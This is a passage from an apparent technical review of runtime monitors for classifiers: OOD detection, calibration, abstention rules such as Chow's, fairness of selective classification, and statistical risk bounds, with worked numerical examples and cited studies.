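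The logit boxes were the most selective. The detector erred on about 38% of the images they rejected, compared with 22% for each of the other two monitors. Adding the image-property limits to the other two monitors lowered acceptance by 13 points without reducing the risk. The cone's limits are written in human terms, and on this test set they barely tracked the detector's errors. The detector erred on 19.6% of images inside the cone and 22.4% of those outside it.

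Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors' combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random, independently and at the same rates, would also have gains that nearly added up.

The boxes have a blind spot that may explain part of their low catch. They check the logits of reported detections, so they have nothing to check when the model reports no runway. The detector found 78.1% of the runways and 86.9% of its detections were correct, which works out at about 484 missed runways and 260 false detections. At least 224 test images, about a tenth, therefore had a missed runway and no detection to examine. (These figures also imply errors on at least 21.9% of images, slightly more than the reported 20.2%, so the two results probably come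 from different settings.)

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with five effects at three strengths each. The cone monitor could not respond because the recorded position and attitude did not change. Three of the 15 conditions show how differently the other two monitors behaved.

| Condition | Errors with no monitor | Image properties: accepted | Risk on accepted | Logit boxes: accepted | Risk on accepted |
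|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight brightening | 28.1% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 84.9% | 25.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 80.6% | 40.6% | 83.0% | 39.3% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | none accepted | 86.8% | 88.6% |

Under heavy noise, the image-property monitor missed no errors because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% that the detector got right. It missed no errors in six of the 15 conditions, but it rejected every image in five of those and 99.8% in the sixth. Rejecting nearly everything may well be the right response for a landing aircraft, but it doesn't show that the monitor can tell good outputs from bad.

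In the same noise, the logit boxes did worse than accepting images at random: they accepted most images, and the accepted ones had a higher error rate than the whole set. Dario and colleagues explain that whatever disturbs the model also disturbs a monitor that relies on the model's internal values. They recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and leaving finer decisions to the boxes. Both monitors failed on frosted blur, presumably because it leaves the four image properties within their usual ranges. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with these monitors are available too rarely for safety-critical use.

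### Do common detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to scores like confidence or feature distance can make them reliable OOD detectors. Their argument has four steps:

1. The purpose of OOD detection is to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution.
2. A classifier learns only what helps it to tell its own classes apart.
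3. A feature distance therefore measures whether an input is unusual in those respects, and a confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which of its labels to assign.
4. An input from elsewhere can have ordinary features and a confident label, and an input from the training distribution can have neither. Some errors will therefore remain whatever formula turns features or logits into a score.

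For the second and third steps, they trained a network to 95% accuracy on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature distance scored 0.537. The network only had to separate cats from airplanes and trucks, so it did not need the features that separate cats from dogs.

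Even when the features differ, a detector has to weigh the right ones. Li and colleagues used OOD data to pick the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the feature distance by more than ten points on average. But directions picked for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs the model will encounter can't pick them this way.

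Confidence is an unreliable way to detect OOD inputs because models can be unsure about images from the training distribution and confident about images from outside it. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several acceptable labels. Models are unsure about these photographs, and the AUROC for telling them from OOD images was only about 0.6. Models were also as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about ordinary images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

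Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies. Training a model to be unsure on a collection of outliers improved detection on most test sets, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten points. Adding an "other" class worked for inputs that resembled that class's training examples. When the class contained cups and skyscrapers, the network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but failed on hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its regular classes. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate, whether or not OOD inputs exist. Larger models do better, but the largest one tested still had more than 5% error from features that do not separate OOD inputs from familiar ones.

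Modelling the distribution of the inputs and flagging those with low probability density does not solve the problem, even when the model is perfect. Li and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. Suppose in-distribution values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model treats −2 and +2 as equally unusual, though +2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is 0.86, whereas rejecting the highest values gives 0.92. The better rule requires knowing on which side the OOD values lie, and the in-distribution data do not contain that information.

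The experiments support the second, third and fourth steps well. The first step is a choice of goal, and a safety engineer may choose differently. If the aim is to catch errors, a score that measures doubt about the label is close to what the engineer wants. The model may well pick the wrong label for a photograph of several objects, so rejecting the photograph can be sensible even though it is in-distribution. Accepting the dogs that pass as cats is a failure under either goal.

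### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues start from this other goal, reasoning that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs before they do harm. Resemblance to the training data is only a proxy for correctness, and a poorly defined one. When an image of a dog is so corrupted that a person can barely recognise it, researchers have to decide for themselves whether it is OOD and even whether its label still applies. Correctness is unambiguous, and anyone with labelled test data can compute it. Monitors should therefore be judged by the errors they catch rather than by the proxy.

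As noted earlier, even a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments, which supports the claim that OOD detection is an imperfect stand-in for error detection. A further experiment suggests that relying on this stand-in can also lead developers to pick the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 27 test sets and two networks, scoring each once on detecting OOD inputs and once on detecting errors, and found that the rankings differed. A box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting OOD inputs.

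The best reply is that developers can compute correctness only for the conditions they have collected and labelled. A monitor that catches 90% of errors on those data may catch only 10% under other conditions, and nobody will find out in service, where the true answers are missing. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a precaution against this. Hodge and colleagues make a similar argument about safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The claims in a safety case depend on the ODD, so they no longer apply outside it, even when the model is right.

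In the runway experiment, a developer who chose a monitor by its performance on clean images would have chosen the logit boxes. Under heavy noise, the logit boxes accepted 87% of the images, and the outputs for nearly nine in ten of those were wrong. The crude check on image properties rejected all the noisy images, but in fog, most of the images it rejected had correct outputs.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD data in the test sets used to count errors, which would have exposed the weakness of the boxes. Where labelled data exist, the right way to compare monitors is by how many errors they catch at a given acceptance rate. Beyond those data, developers can't count errors, and the reason to reject inputs is the lack of evidence that the model works on them. A developer who rejects inputs for this reason should still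 report how often this happens and, where possible, how many of the rejected inputs the model would have got right.

### When detection can be learned

The precaution works only if a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs after training on familiar ones alone. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), proved that in general it can't. In their setup, an algorithm receives examples from the training distribution and produces a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. At run time, a share α of inputs is OOD, and the rule's risk is

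R(α) = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is its error rate on in-distribution inputs and R_out its error rate on OOD inputs. (In the full version, R_in also counts cases that the rule accepts but puts in the wrong class.) Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

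The first obstacle is overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs. Suppose 20% of each are images that cannot be told apart, and let α be the fraction of all inputs that are OOD. The best rule accepts these images if α is below one half and rejects them if it is above. The lowest achievable risk is therefore the smaller of 0.2 × α and 0.2 × (1 − α). An algorithm that has seen no OOD inputs cannot know α, so it cannot pick the right rule for every α, however many training examples it has.

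Detection can still be unlearnable without overlap, because a finite sample leaves gaps and an OOD distribution could lie in any of them. For rules built from standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result is little help in practice. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α or on a threshold. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

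Fang and colleagues show that detection can still be learnable if a minimum distance separates out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from in-distribution ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe a general procedure that accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the assumptions and the training examples could have produced it. If every OOD input is known to be more than a distance τ from every in-distribution one, the procedure accepts any input within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as training examples accumulate.

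The number of examples a detector needs depends on how widely the familiar inputs spread. If their spread has a known limit, a developer can fix a sufficient number in advance. Otherwise, no single number is enough for every distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri get similar results when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and one of the two groups has a sufficiently smooth probability density. They also prove that a lack of overlap is not enough on its own, even if the number of examples may vary from one distribution to another.

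All the positive results assume a gap between inputs inside the envelope and those outside it, which nobody has collected yet. A large gap is plausible when a fault makes a camera produce pure noise. Gradual changes such as dusk or thickening fog leave no gap, and a new kind of object may differ from a familiar one only in details.

### A benchmark with a trained class among the unknowns

Theory gives no general guarantee, so developers rely on benchmarks, which can be faulty. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (July 2026) reported on a test that used scanned documents from the Tobacco collection. A detector based on how a model's internal values change when parts of the model are switched off had an AUROC of 0.326. This is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the detector tended to rate the supposedly unfamiliar documents as more familiar than the others.

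The test treated memos as the out-of-distribution class, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. When Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained, the same detector scored 0.911. A plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937, so the more elaborate detector had no advantage.

Balachandran proposes a quick test for this mistake. A simple classifier trained with labels for both can easily separate a trained class from the others, but a detector that has only the reference data scores that class as ordinary. The test therefore flags any benchmark where the classifier is nearly perfect and the best detector scores below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

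The test flagged one of 24 standard dataset pairs, two photograph collections with closely related classes. Balachandran attributes this flag to the difficulty of the task. The leak was therefore a fault in the construction of one document test, with no sign of it in the standard pairs. A different kind of contamination is more common. Balachandran cites a 2023 study which found that some widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet consisted mostly of images of objects that belong to ImageNet classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image gets a lower score.

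With the leak removed, the detectors still scored well below the labelled classifier on the hardest material. On newsgroup messages about Macintosh hardware, which were left out of training, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.882 and the three detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. The model's internal values contained the information needed to identify these messages as new, but the detectors could not find it without examples, much as Li and colleagues argue.

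## Calibration and the decision to abstain

A monitor that scores each case still needs a threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention, and on how often the model is wrong at each score. If the score is a reliable probability, the threshold can be found with simple arithmetic, but the same calculation can lead to the wrong action when the score is unreliable.

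### Stated confidence and observed frequency

A classifier usually reports a confidence s(x) along with its answer f(x), such as the softmax confidence described earlier. The classifier is calibrated if

P(f(X) = Y | s(X) = t) = t for every confidence t,

so that of the cases given 80%, 80% are correct.

Few cases have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences, weighted by the number of cases:

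ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n the total. Take 1,000 test cases from an invented model.

| Average confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Difference (points) | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |

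The expected calibration error (ECE) is 7 percentage points. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest single difference, is 10 points. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum for risk-averse applications, because an average can hide a large error.

Errors can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose a bin holds 100 cases at 82% confidence, of which 92 are correct, and 100 at 88%, of which 78 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although confidence is off by 10 points in both groups. Narrower bins would reveal this, but they hold fewer cases. With 20 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy is typically off by about 9 points. The ECE counts every difference as positive, so this noise raises it even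 for a perfectly calibrated model. For a squared version of the measure, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases used to compute it.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for every group

The first section's example model had an error rate of 3.4% on a test set of mostly daytime images. If it reports 96.6% confidence for every image, it is perfectly calibrated on that test set. But it is right 98% of the time by day and 70% by night, so its confidence is slightly too low by day and far too high by night. Calibration only requires confidence to match the average accuracy over all cases with the same confidence, and here those cases include both day and night images.

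A model's calibration on pooled data may not hold at each centre. *Deep Learning Artificial Intelligence and Restriction Spectrum Imaging* compared several ways of detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans. With patients pooled from all centres, the three most advanced models were closer to perfect calibration than the alternatives, but at several individual centres the same models departed markedly from it.

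Multicalibration is a stricter requirement under which a model must be calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap. The model above would fail it if "night" were one of the subgroups. Somebody still has to choose the subgroups and collect enough labelled cases from each, so multicalibration does not help with conditions that nobody thought of.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Answering is at least as cheap as abstaining when

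1 − p ≤ c, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c.

If an abstention is penalized a tenth as much as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a classifier should never abstain if an abstention is penalized at least half as much as an error.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the general form of the rule, in which the classifier abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. This form is needed when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and an abstention 0.05. If the probability of a tumour is 60%, answering "tumour" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the model should answer. If the probability is 8%, answering "no tumour" has an expected loss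 of 0.08, so the model should abstain. The model therefore answers when it is 60% sure and abstains when it is 92% sure, which no single confidence threshold could achieve.

The cost c has to include whatever happens after the abstention. In the first section's example, a person took over 200 cases and got 20 wrong, an error rate of 0.10. If the person's time on each case costs as much as 0.02 errors, c is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, and the threshold is 88%.

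The derivation treats p as the true probability, so the rule can make the wrong choice when the model is miscalibrated. With c = 0.2, the invented model answers when its confidence is 80% or more. It answers the 700 cases in its top two bins, makes 100 errors and abstains on 300 cases, for a total loss of 100 + 300 × 0.2 = 160. But answers in the 85% bin are right only 75% of the time, so their average loss is 0.25, more than the 0.2 for abstaining. Abstaining on those cases too would lower the total to 50 + 500 × 0.2 = 150.

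The error in the 95% bin makes no difference here, because the true accuracy of 90% is still above the threshold. Miscalibration does harm only when it puts cases on the wrong side of the threshold, and the ECE doesn't measure that.

### The same test where the disease is rare

Calibration depends on the conditions in which somebody measured it. Consider a medical test with 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people who don't). Out of 1,000 people tested:

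| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

If a clinic treats people whose probability of disease exceeds 50%, a positive test justifies treatment in the first population but not in the second. If the clinic keeps using the 69% figure in the second population, 98 of the 116 people it treats there will be healthy.

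Chow's rule goes wrong in the same way. With c = 0.4, it requires 60% confidence, so a model that still reports 69% answers "disease" and is wrong 84% of the time. With the correct probability, the rule would have chosen "no disease" at 84% confidence.

Only the overall share of positive results changes, falling from 26% to 11.6%. The test has not deteriorated, and each positive result looks like the earlier ones, so a monitor that checks cases one at a time would find nothing unusual.

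The correction is easy for someone who knows the new prevalence. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 20% prevalence the odds go from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. At 2% they go from 0.0204 to 0.184, or 16%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, which may be false if, for example, one population's patients are at an earlier stage of the disease. An operational envelope for such a test should therefore state a range of prevalence as well as the type of patient.

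### Calibration at new hospitals

Clinical researchers often check calibration by fitting a line to the odds of the outcome:

log-odds of outcome = a + b × log-odds of prediction.

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A positive intercept means the model underestimates risk, and a slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme.

*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after a repair of the aorta. At the hospital where researchers developed it, the calibration intercept was 0.005 and the slope 1.007, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. At a second hospital, the intercept was 1.633 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 2.361). If the shift was uniform, the true odds were about five times the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20%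 would have a true risk of about 56%. The slope, 0.859, was not significantly different from 1, and the model still ranked patients well. Patients at the second hospital stayed longer on average, and the researchers suggest this was due to differences in care, discharge policies or referrals, none of which is a property of an individual patient's scan.

Other studies found a similar pattern. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from a new region. The model ranked them well, with an AUROC near 0.90, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* also found similar ranking across settings, but calibration drifted on more recent data, probably because the outcome's frequency had changed.

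Ranking can also get worse on outside data, though. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested predictions of long intensive-care stays after heart surgery. On outside data, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.65 and the calibration slope from 0.97 to 0.63. The average predicted risk was still within about 5% of the observed rate, so checking only the average would have missed both problems.

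A hospital can recalibrate a model by estimating a and b from its own patients. As long as b is positive, this leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it can correct calibration but not ranking. The hospital also needs local records with known outcomes. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* evaluated a risk index at an academic hospital and two mainly rural satellite hospitals. It proposes supplementing the records of smaller sites with additional data.

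### Risk against acceptance rate

Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of risk on accepted inputs against acceptance rate. The table lists four points on this curve for the invented model. The "ideal" column assumes an oracle that accepts all 790 correct answers before any wrong one. The oracle's risk is zero up to an acceptance rate of 79% and 1 − 0.79/a at any higher acceptance rate a.

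| Bins accepted | Acceptance rate | Risk on accepted inputs | Ideal risk | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 95% and 85% | 70% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3 |
| 95% to 75% | 90% | 18.9% | 12.2% | 6.7 |
| All | 100% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0 |

The curve depends only on the order in which the model accepts cases. If the developer replaces the four confidence levels with the observed accuracies of 90%, 75%, 65% and 60%, the ECE drops to zero, but the order and the curve stay the same. Another model with the same accuracy might report 79% for every case. It would also be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would give no reason to reject one case rather than another, and rejecting cases at random leaves the risk at 21%.

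Calibration helps the developer choose a point on the curve, because Chow's rule gives the threshold directly when confidence is calibrated. Otherwise, the developer has to measure the risk at each threshold on labelled cases from the conditions of use, and needs further assumptions to guarantee that risk for new cases.

Abstaining more often can increase a model's error rate on the cases it still answers. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which the model is more accurate than it is across all cases above the band. Raising the threshold from a to b removes the cases in between, which lowers the average accuracy exactly when the model was more accurate on those cases than on the ones that remain.

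Doku tested this on film recommendations, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. This measure worked well when the difficulty was that some users or films had too few ratings. When the test data came from a later period, accuracy fell at three steps as the threshold rose, which was no better than with random abstention. Having many old ratings helps little once tastes have changed. Accuracy fell at only one or two steps when the measure was based on how recent the ratings were or on disagreement between several models.

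Rankings can also get worse in a new domain and recover with local data. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model trained to predict which forecasts would have large errors. On the data collections it was trained for, its scores had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 with the actual errors. The correlations were lower on new collections, but improved in every case after the researchers adapted the model using 30% of the new data.

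### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap in the table's last column to five sources.

| Source | What goes wrong | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Some cases are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier errs on them | Repeated labelling, training that tolerates wrong labels |
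| Limited model | The model errs where the best possible classifier would not | A larger model, or training by a stronger one |
| Ranking | The model accepts cases it is likely to get wrong ahead of cases it is likely to get right | Averaging several models, or training a network to predict errors |
| Sampling | The test set is finite, so the measured gap is partly chance | More validation data |
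| Training and shift | Training stopped short of the best fit, or conditions have changed | Better training, adaptation to the new conditions |

They present the gap as at most the sum of these five terms, but the terms overlap, so they are not shares of the gap. Suppose a model is wrong on 12% of the cases it accepts, the oracle would be wrong on none, and the best possible classifier would be wrong on 5% of the same cases. Noise then accounts for 5 points and the limited model for the other 7, which add up to the entire gap before the ranking term is counted. The ranking term measures how much lower the risk would be if the model had accepted different cases. The printed formula for the limited-model term also needs correcting, because it gives zero for a model that answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question, even if the right answer is nearly always "no".

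The experiments are more convincing than the formula. Rabanser and Papernot compared several confidence measures for three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides all logits by a constant T. It improved the ECE of every network but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order of the cases.

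Temperature scaling never changes the order of cases by confidence when there are two classes, but it occasionally does when there are more. For logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3), the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second case then ranks above the first. Earlier studies found small improvements in ranking from this effect. Histogram binning gives every case in a bin the same confidence, which can improve calibration but discards the order within the bin.

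Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test of whether the ranking could be better. A developer trains a small second network to predict the model's errors from the model's internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain information about errors that the confidence leaves out. The second network brought almost no improvement on ten-class photographs. On CIFAR-100 and photographs of cars, it was considerably better than ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence, but little better than the averaged networks.

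These results apply to familiar conditions. The gap was wider on corrupted test images and on tissue images from a different hospital, and it grew with the severity of the corruption. Confidence becomes a worse guide to errors as errors become more common, much as the logit boxes did on noisy runway images.

### Noise in the world and scarce data

Chow's rule does not distinguish between two possible causes of a 60% confidence. The outcome may be partly random, like the toss of a slightly biased coin, so that more data would not help (aleatoric uncertainty). Or the outcome may be predictable, but the model has seen too few similar cases to learn how to predict it (epistemic uncertainty).

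Franc and Paplham separate them by means of regret, the expected loss of the learned model minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. Their rule abstains when the regret exceeds a chosen cost. If errors cost 1 and correct answers nothing, then

total uncertainty = 1 − max_y p(y | x, D),

regret = average over θ of max_y p(y | x, θ) − max_y p(y | x, D).

D is the training data, θ ranges over the possible versions of the model, and p(y | x, D) is the average of their predictions, weighted by how plausible D makes each version. Subtracting regret from total uncertainty leaves the part due to noise.

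| What the plausible versions predict | Top probability | Total uncertainty | Due to noise | Due to scarce data (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give "yes" a probability of 60% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% of the weight is on versions certain of "yes", 40% on versions certain of "no" | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If abstaining costs 0.3, Chow's rule rejects both cases. The regret rule, with the same cost, answers the first and rejects the second.

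In Franc and Paplham's running example, noise is lowest where training data is scarce. The training inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which is lowest at x = −8. Under squared-error loss and a penalty of 1 for abstaining, someone who knew the true relationship should predict only for x between about −12.7 and −3.3. Only about one training input in 1,800 falls in that range. A learned model that abstained based only on noise would therefore predict where it had almost no data.

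In 3,000 trials on simulated data from random cubic curves, the regret rule had the lowest regret at every training-set size. With few examples, it did about the same as the rule based on total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty came from scarce data. With more examples, the total-uncertainty rule increasingly reacted to noise alone. The test is limited because it measured the quantity the regret rule minimises and gave the models both the form of the curves and the amount of noise. For neural networks, developers can only approximate the set of plausible versions of the model. If all the versions share a mistaken assumption, their predictions will agree and the regret will look small.

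Which rule to use depends on the fallback. If no one can predict a case better than chance, passing it to a person takes time and doesn't reduce errors, so the model should answer, as the regret rule prescribes. If the fallback is to stop a vehicle, stopping prevents harm whatever the source of the doubt, so total uncertainty is the better guide. Regret is also useful for deciding which cases to label next.

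### Unequal abstention across groups

An abstention threshold that raises average accuracy can lower accuracy for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading associations. In one, models learn to recognise fluid around the lungs partly from the chest tubes used to treat it, so they do badly on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

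Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. When the model judged hair colour from photographs of celebrities, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. When the model judged whether one sentence follows from another and answered only half the cases, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

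The effect of abstention depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Give each case a signed confidence, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong, with zero meaning 50% sure. Suppose these values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for group A and −0.5 for group B. If the model answers everything, its accuracy is 84% for A and 31% for B. If it answers only when its signed confidence is at least 1 in either direction, accuracy rises to 96% for A but falls to 18% for B, because most of B's confident answers are wrong. With nine members of A for every member of B, overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%, so the average does not reveal the decline for B. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including this one, abstention helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and harms one whose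 accuracy starts below.

Their remedy was to train the model to minimise its loss on the group where it performed worst. Accuracy was then more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstention improved it for every group. This training method requires group labels, which developers may not have.

Later studies have also measured how often each group gets an answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, prove that a single threshold gives all groups equal acceptance rates at every setting only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. They tested three models that match images to text on photographs of water birds and land birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds. One common score is the difference between the two highest logits. At a target acceptance rate of 80%, it left the least accepted group 13 to 22 points below the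 overall acceptance rate. Using the highest logit alone cut this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall risk by about 2 points. Swapping the backgrounds changed the logit difference, so that score partly measured whether bird and background matched.

The same change did not work on photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass and water. It reduced the acceptance gap by at most 4.3 points and raised the risk in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the original score would have worked at least as well. Sahoo and colleagues recommend routinely comparing a change with added noise, because noise makes any score more even across groups by making it less informative.

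Models often abstain more for some groups than for others, but not always. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict how students will answer questions abstained about 20% of the time overall. The rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. Equal abstention rates would not guarantee equal treatment, because the remaining errors can still be uneven. On an income-prediction task, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertain cases improved overall accuracy but left a difference of 0.4 between the false negative rates of white men and black women.

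The consequences of abstaining depend on what happens to the cases the model leaves undecided. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, consider a lender whose model abstains on uncertain loan applications. Groups with sparse credit records get more uncertain predictions, so their members more often face a slower manual review that varies with the loan officer. The officer doesn't know who will repay either, so the review may be no more accurate than the model. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstaining above an uncertainty threshold, though neutral in form, risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They consider it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions.

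## Statistical guarantees and the assumptions behind them

A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest observed risk will usually see a higher risk on new data, because part of that threshold's success was luck. Several methods account for this and give an upper bound on the risk that holds with a stated probability. They all use a calibration set of labelled cases held out from training, and assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases in a precise sense.

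### Counting errors among accepted cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the risk on accepted inputs by counting errors. Suppose a developer has 1,250 calibration cases, and at some threshold the model accepts 1,000 of them and gets 10 wrong. The observed risk is 1%, but a model with a true risk of 1.5% would do at least this well more than one time in ten. If the true risk is b, the probability of 10 errors or fewer is

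Σ_{j=0}^{10} C(1000, j) b^j (1 − b)^(1000−j),

where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 1,000. The upper bound is the b at which this probability equals a small number δ. With δ = 5%, the bound is 1.69%, and a developer who computes bounds this way will go wrong with at most 5% of calibration sets.

That holds for one threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's program searches for the best threshold by repeated halving. If the bound is below the target, it tries accepting more cases, and otherwise fewer. With 1,250 cases this takes 11 steps (log₂ 1,250 ≈ 10.3, rounded up). Each bound has its own chance of failing, so the program computes each one with δ/11.

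| Accepted cases | Errors | Thresholds allowed for | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,250 | 2.9% |

Strictly, the bound should allow for more than 11 thresholds. The proof is for 11 thresholds fixed in advance, but the program picks each one after counting the errors at the one before. Allowing for all 1,250 thresholds that the program could have reached fixes this problem but gives the looser bound in the last row.

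The bounds held in the experiments. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a network that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1%. With a target risk of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and misclassified 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and misclassified 4.9% of those.

### Conformal prediction

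The guarantee in conformal prediction applies to a set of answers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the most common version.

1. Keep n labelled cases out of training.
2. Give each one a score for how badly the model's output fits the right answer. For a numerical prediction this can be the size of the error, and for a classifier, 1 minus the probability it gave to the right class.
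3. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every answer that would score q or less.

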